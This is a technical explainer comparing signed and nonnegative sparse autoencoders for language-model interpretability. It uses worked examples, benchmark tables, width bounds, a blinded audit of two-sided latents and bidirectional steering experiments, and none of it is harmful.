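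As an illustration, they generated pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "man" or "woman", and show a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". But each sentence contained exactly one of the two words. An axis and two separate features differ on inputs that contain both or neither. Suppose a network stores "man" as (1,0) and "woman" as (0,1), and the signed latent has the direction (1,−1)/√2:

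| Input | Activation | Two nonnegative latents | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | (1,0) | 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| a woman | (0,1) | 0, 1 | −0.71 |
| a man and a woman | (1,1) | 1, 1 | 0 |
| a table | (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0 |

The signed latent separates the sentence pairs perfectly but gives a couple and a table the same code. If the network stored "woman" as (−1,0) instead, one signed latent would lose no information. The sentence pairs are therefore not enough to determine whether gender is one feature or two.

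### AbsTopK on five numbers

The SAE that Zhu and colleagues propose uses AbsTopK, which keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, including their signs, and sets the rest to zero. It follows from the same derivation as TopK once one drops the sign constraint. Training minimizes only the squared error, because k already fixes the sparsity. With k = 2, the two rules treat five encoder outputs as follows:

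| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 0.9 | −1.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| AbsTopK | 0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the five directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is the sum of the squared outputs that a rule discards. That sum is 2.09 for TopK and 0.62 for AbsTopK.

AbsTopK can do worse than TopK when directions overlap. Suppose three unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie in a plane, 120° apart. If the input is d₁, its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½. TopK keeps the 1 and sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. AbsTopK with k = 2 also keeps one of the −½ values, which exist only because the directions overlap. If it keeps the one for d₂, it reconstructs d₁ − ½d₂, with a squared error of ¼. Trained encoder weights can reduce such errors, but a signed encoder has to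 filter out overlaps of both signs, while ReLU removes the negative ones automatically.

### Results on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions. For TopK and AbsTopK, k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 in Pythia to 256 in Qwen3. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error and the highest loss recovered at most sparsity levels. JumpReLU may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers varied its sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

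They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a collection of SAE evaluations, on eight combinations of model and layer. The table gives the average of the eight scores. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | What a high score means | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | editing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Absorption | latents for first letters don't skip words | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
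| Spurious correlation removal | removing latents stops a classifier from confusing gender with profession | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | removing the latents of one class harms only the classifier for that class | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| RAVEL | an edit changes one fact about an entity and leaves the others alone | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sparse probing | a few latents suffice to classify a text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

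AbsTopK scored best in 40 of the 48 individual comparisons. It leads most clearly on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which both measure the effect of removing selected latents. Removing one signed gender latent removes both ends of the axis, whereas a nonnegative SAE may need two removals. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* leaves out both tests because a 2026 audit cast doubt on their reliability. On the other four tests, AbsTopK's average lead over the better baseline is only 0.01 to 0.02.

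To steer the model toward safer behavior, Zhu and colleagues fixed a latent at a chosen value. They measured safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each cell gives the MMLU score followed by the HarmBench score, and higher is better for both.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
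| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

Among the SAEs, AbsTopK had the best scores in all four layers. Its advantage is clearest in Gemma, where steering lowered MMLU by about 1 point with AbsTopK and by 3 to 4 points with the other two. AbsTopK was always within 1 point of difference-in-means, but did worse on HarmBench in three of the four layers.

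This test steers the model in only one direction, so it doesn't need a latent whose positive and negative values are both useful. The sign constraint also doesn't limit steering, because it restricts only the codes that the encoder computes, and anyone editing the activations can still set a nonnegative latent to −5. AbsTopK's advantage must therefore come from the directions it learned.

### Twice as many rays

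A signed latent can add its decoder direction d or the opposite direction, −d, to a reconstruction, so P signed latents provide 2P rays, while P nonnegative latents provide P. Zhu and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same width, so AbsTopK had twice as many rays as the others.

A TopK SAE with 2P latents can reproduce AbsTopK exactly if it has a second copy of every latent with the signs of the encoder weights, bias and direction reversed. For the five numbers above, the ten encoder outputs are 0.9, −1.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.7 and −0.9, 1.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.7. The two largest are 1.4 and 0.9, and they give the same reconstruction as AbsTopK. The wider TopK SAE can also use directions that don't form opposite pairs, so its lowest possible error is no higher than that of AbsTopK.

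A similar argument sets a limit on the other side if one searches for the best codes instead of using an encoder. P signed latents then can't do worse than P nonnegative ones, since they may simply avoid negative values. With the same number of active latents, the lowest possible errors satisfy

E_nonneg(2P) ≤ E_signed(P) ≤ E_nonneg(P)

We should therefore expect a signed SAE to have lower error at equal width, whether or not concepts have two ends. Where the signed error falls in this range would be more informative. If nearly all useful directions came in opposite pairs, P signed latents would do as well as 2P nonnegative ones. Equal width is still a reasonable comparison for someone who wants the smallest dictionary, because doubling the width doubles the number of parameters.

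With a real encoder, the right-hand inequality can fail, as in the example with three overlapping directions. This may explain why later results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK on Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, and they noted the inconsistency. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared the two methods with 50 active latents on language models and an image generator. AbsTopK explained more of the variance (R²) in three of six comparisons and less in the other three, always by less than two percentage points.

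Hu and colleagues got better results from BiJumpReLU, which gives each latent a positive and a negative threshold. On Wikipedia text in Gemma 2 2B, it explained 97.3 percent of the variance, compared with 94.9 percent for JumpReLU. The extra rays at equal width could account for part of this gain too.

Nelson and colleagues chose signed latents for a different reason. They want separate training runs to return the same dictionary and codes, and the classical theory of sparse coding guarantees unique codes when

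μ < 1/(2k − 1)

where μ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions and k is the number of active latents. An antipodal pair has an absolute cosine near 1, so it breaks this condition for practically any k. But the condition is for signed codes. If codes can't be negative, d and −d can't stand in for each other, so a pair does not by itself make the codes ambiguous.

Signed latents also bring back the sign ambiguity of the SVD. One run may return "man" as the positive end of a latent, and the next may return "woman". Nelson and colleagues use a definition of identifiability that allows such flips. Their complete method was more stable than TopK and had a lower error, but it also changes other parts of the SAE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signed latents.

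### Two thresholds and a formula for the width

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services, describes the signed SAE that faced a rival of twice the width. It builds on the gated SAE, which separates the decision whether a latent is active from the calculation of its strength. For a latent with direction d, let t = d·(a − c) and u = αt + β, where α and β are trained. The code is

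- ReLU(g₊t + m) if u > δ₊
- −ReLU(−g₋t + m) if u < −δ₋
- 0 otherwise

The thresholds δ₊ and δ₋, the gains g₊ and g₋ and the offset m are also trained. Suppose the values of t are the five numbers from before, both thresholds are 0.5, the gains and α are 1, and β and m are 0. The code is then (0.9, −1.4, 0, 0, 0.7). Three latents are active, whereas AbsTopK always keeps k. The researchers found that the two sides don't need separate thresholds and gains, since a version that shared them explained slightly more variance (R² of 0.719 against 0.717).

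They also calculate how much width signed latents should save. Suppose a nonnegative SAE has one latent for each of H features, and a fraction p of the features belong to opposite pairs. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the pH/2 pairs and one for each of the (1 − p)H other features, which adds up to

H(1 − p/2)

If a tenth of 32,768 features belong to pairs of opposites, the signed SAE needs about 31,130 latents. It would need half as many latents as features only if every feature had an opposite.

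The formula worked as expected on artificial data with 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions. The mean squared error was 0.0130 with 128 nonnegative latents, and 0.0100 with either 256 nonnegative latents or 128 signed ones. Superposition made the task harder. In a test with 16 opposite pairs in two dimensions, fewer than 5 percent of the pairs ended up in a single clean latent when two or more pairs were active at the same time.

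### Half the width at six sites

In the main experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream in a middle layer of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to nonnegative gated SAEs with either 32,768 or 16,384 latents, at an average of 64 active latents. Latents that are never active are called "dead". Each difference in the table is the signed SAE's result minus the nonnegative SAE's, averaged over three training runs.

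| Site | R², rival twice as wide | Dead share, rival twice as wide | R², equal width | Dead share, equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
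| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The signed SAE roughly matched a nonnegative SAE twice as wide at all six sites. This may be because of dead latents rather than because almost every feature has an opposite, as the width formula would imply. At the Pythia MLP site, 73.7 percent of the wide nonnegative SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 8,600 in use. The narrow nonnegative SAE also had about 8,600 live latents there, while the signed one had more than 16,000. Doubling the nonnegative SAE's width therefore added almost no live latents, and its R² hardly changed. The experiment shows that this signed SAE had fewer dead latents than this nonnegative one, but it doesn't show how well a nonnegative SAE would perform with 32,768 live latents.

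Having no dead latents doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction. At the same site, AbsTopK with 32,768 latents had no dead ones but reached a lower R² (0.666) than the wide nonnegative SAE (0.711) and the full-width version of the new signed SAE (0.741). AbsTopK kept its own type of encoder in this comparison, so the difference doesn't come only from how each method selects latents. Still, the result shows that removing the sign constraint isn't enough to improve reconstruction.

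The full-width signed SAE failed badly in SmolLM3's residual stream. Its R² at 64 active latents was about zero, and −4.3 in the worst run, while every other method at that site explained at least 99 percent of the variance. In the typical run, the failure began within ten training steps of when the thresholds started to change. Half-width trial runs also became unstable unless training periodically reset the thresholds of dead latents, so width alone wasn't the cause. No run with these resets collapsed. The wide nonnegative SAE stayed stable in all 24 runs.

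The two signed SAEs also differ in how often their latents use both signs. By the paper's measure of balance, 71 to 96 percent of AbsTopK's live latents at half width used the two signs about equally, depending on the site, compared with 4 to 28 percent for the gated signed SAE. Both had the same activations and the same width, so the share of balanced latents depends largely on the method and can't be used to estimate how many concepts have two ends.

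### Do the two sides have opposite meanings?

The researchers tested this in a blinded audit. They sampled 25 latents that used both signs from the half-width SAE at each site, 150 in total. For each latent, they collected 12 text fragments in which it was positive and 12 in which it was negative. In each set of 12, eight were the strongest examples and four were random. They marked the token where the latent was active but removed the size and sign of the code.

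Two language models acted as judges. Each described both sides and then chose one of four relations: coherent opposition, the same subject without opposition, unrelated meanings, or unclear. The researchers added several controls:

- 30 random pairings of sides from different latents
- 30 AbsTopK latents
- 30 pairs of nearly opposite latents from the nonnegative gated SAE
- 12 cases in which both sets of fragments came from the same side of one latent
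- 10 cases with a known answer

Of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed, two (1.5 percent) had opposite meanings on their two sides, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 4.7 percent. The random pairings had none, a difference that was not significant. The judges found the two sides unrelated for 64 percent of the signed latents, 59 percent of the AbsTopK latents, 63 percent of the nonnegative pairs and 65 percent of the random pairings. One of the few real axes, in Pythia's residual stream, had concrete, countable plural nouns at one end and abstract ones at the other.

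The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and they recognized fragments from the same side as related in only 75 percent of cases. They also found both sides at least partly interpretable for just 36 percent of the latents, and a judge can't name an opposition between sides that have no clear meaning. But both judges could recognize an obvious opposition, since they correctly labeled all four clear examples. The audit is good evidence that most two-sided latents are not readable axes, at least in models of this size.

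The result counts against the broader claim that sign constraints routinely split concepts in two, because the nonnegative pairs were no more likely than random ones to look like halves of the same concept. It doesn't rule out axes that join two such halves. The half-width SAE had thousands of latents that used both signs, and 1.5 percent of them would still be dozens of axes. Gender could easily be one.

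### Steering one latent both ways

A second experiment tested the effects of the two sides. The researchers changed the code of one latent from its current value z to a new value z*, which changes the activation to

a′ = a + (z* − z)d

They used seven values of z*, from strongly negative to strongly positive codes that the latent takes, on 12 new fragments per latent. For each of the two extreme values, they recorded how the log-probability of every next token changed. The sign-consistency score is minus the correlation between these two sets of changes. It is 1 if the positive and negative edits have exactly opposite effects, and below zero if they tend to have the same effect.

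| What the researchers edited | Sign-consistency score |
|---|---|
| Latents of the gated signed SAE (146) | 0.83 on average, 0.52 to 0.97 by site |
| AbsTopK latents (30) | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Pairs of nearly opposite nonnegative latents (30) | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| Random directions, with edits of the same size | −0.49 to −0.35 |

The effects of a signed latent also changed steadily as its value increased. The researchers conclude that adjusting a signed latent gives steady control in both directions, while adjusting a pair of nonnegative latents does not.

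Part of this result follows from calculus. A small edit changes the output in proportion to its size, so adding and subtracting any direction have opposite effects. The negative scores for random directions show that these edits were too large for that to hold everywhere, since adding and subtracting both mostly damaged the predictions. The signed latents' high scores therefore show that the network responds strongly and almost linearly along their directions, over the range of codes that occur in practice.

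The sign constraint can't by itself explain why the nonnegative pairs scored lower than the signed latents. If two directions are exactly opposite, raising one latent is the same edit as lowering the other, so the pair would steer like a signed latent with that direction. The pairs may have been only roughly opposite, since the researchers picked the best matches available, or the size of the edits may have differed. Sun and colleagues had more success with antipodal pairs in Gemma, where steering toward one latent or the other usually changed the topic as predicted. Dorrell notes that such dense pairs disappear under AbsTopK, so a single signed latent seems to be the simpler description for them.

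### "Not male" and "female"

A latent's positive and negative directions can have opposite effects without representing opposite concepts. Suppose a model gives the next words "he", "she" and "it" the logits 2, 1 and 0, so their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. If someone steers down a latent that affects only "he" until that word's logit falls from 2 to 0, the probabilities become 21, 58 and 21 percent. The latent looks like a gender axis because "she" is now the most likely word, but its negative direction represents only "not male", and the edit added nothing female.

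The sign-consistency score wouldn't reveal this, because raising the logit of "he" by 2 and lowering it by 2 are exactly opposite changes, so this latent would get a perfect score. A better test is to compare "she" with a word unrelated to gender. If the negative end meant "female", the probability of "she" should rise more than that of "it", but in the example both rise by a factor of 2.4.

The two ends of a latent can also have nothing to do with each other. The Amazon researchers calculate what an SAE loses by putting two unrelated features, which never occur together, on opposite sides of one latent. If the features are equally common and their directions have length 1 and cosine c, with c ≤ 0, the best shared direction misses a fraction

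(1 + c)/2

of their squared length. Exactly opposite features lose nothing, and perpendicular ones lose half. For example, the features (1,0) and (0,1) can share the direction (1,−1)/√2, but the latent then reconstructs (1,0) as (½,−½), with a squared error of ½. Training therefore favors features that are already nearly opposite in the network, whatever they mean. As noted earlier, a network may store unrelated features in this way because they rarely occur together.

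Ignoring the sign would make this problem worse. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes latents that depend on products of activations, so the activations a and −a give the same latent value. One latent is then enough when both signs of a direction belong to a single concept. But if the direction represents gender, the latent can't distinguish "man" from "woman", and if the direction represents two unrelated features, the latent responds to both in the same way.

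When a signed latent represents two features, its sign distinguishes them, but each side needs its own label. In Pythia's attention output, one latent was positive on sentences about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and negative on text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. A label based only on the largest positive values would miss the Murdoch companies. Splitting the latent's value z into two features, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), lets people label each side separately without retraining the SAE or changing its reconstruction.
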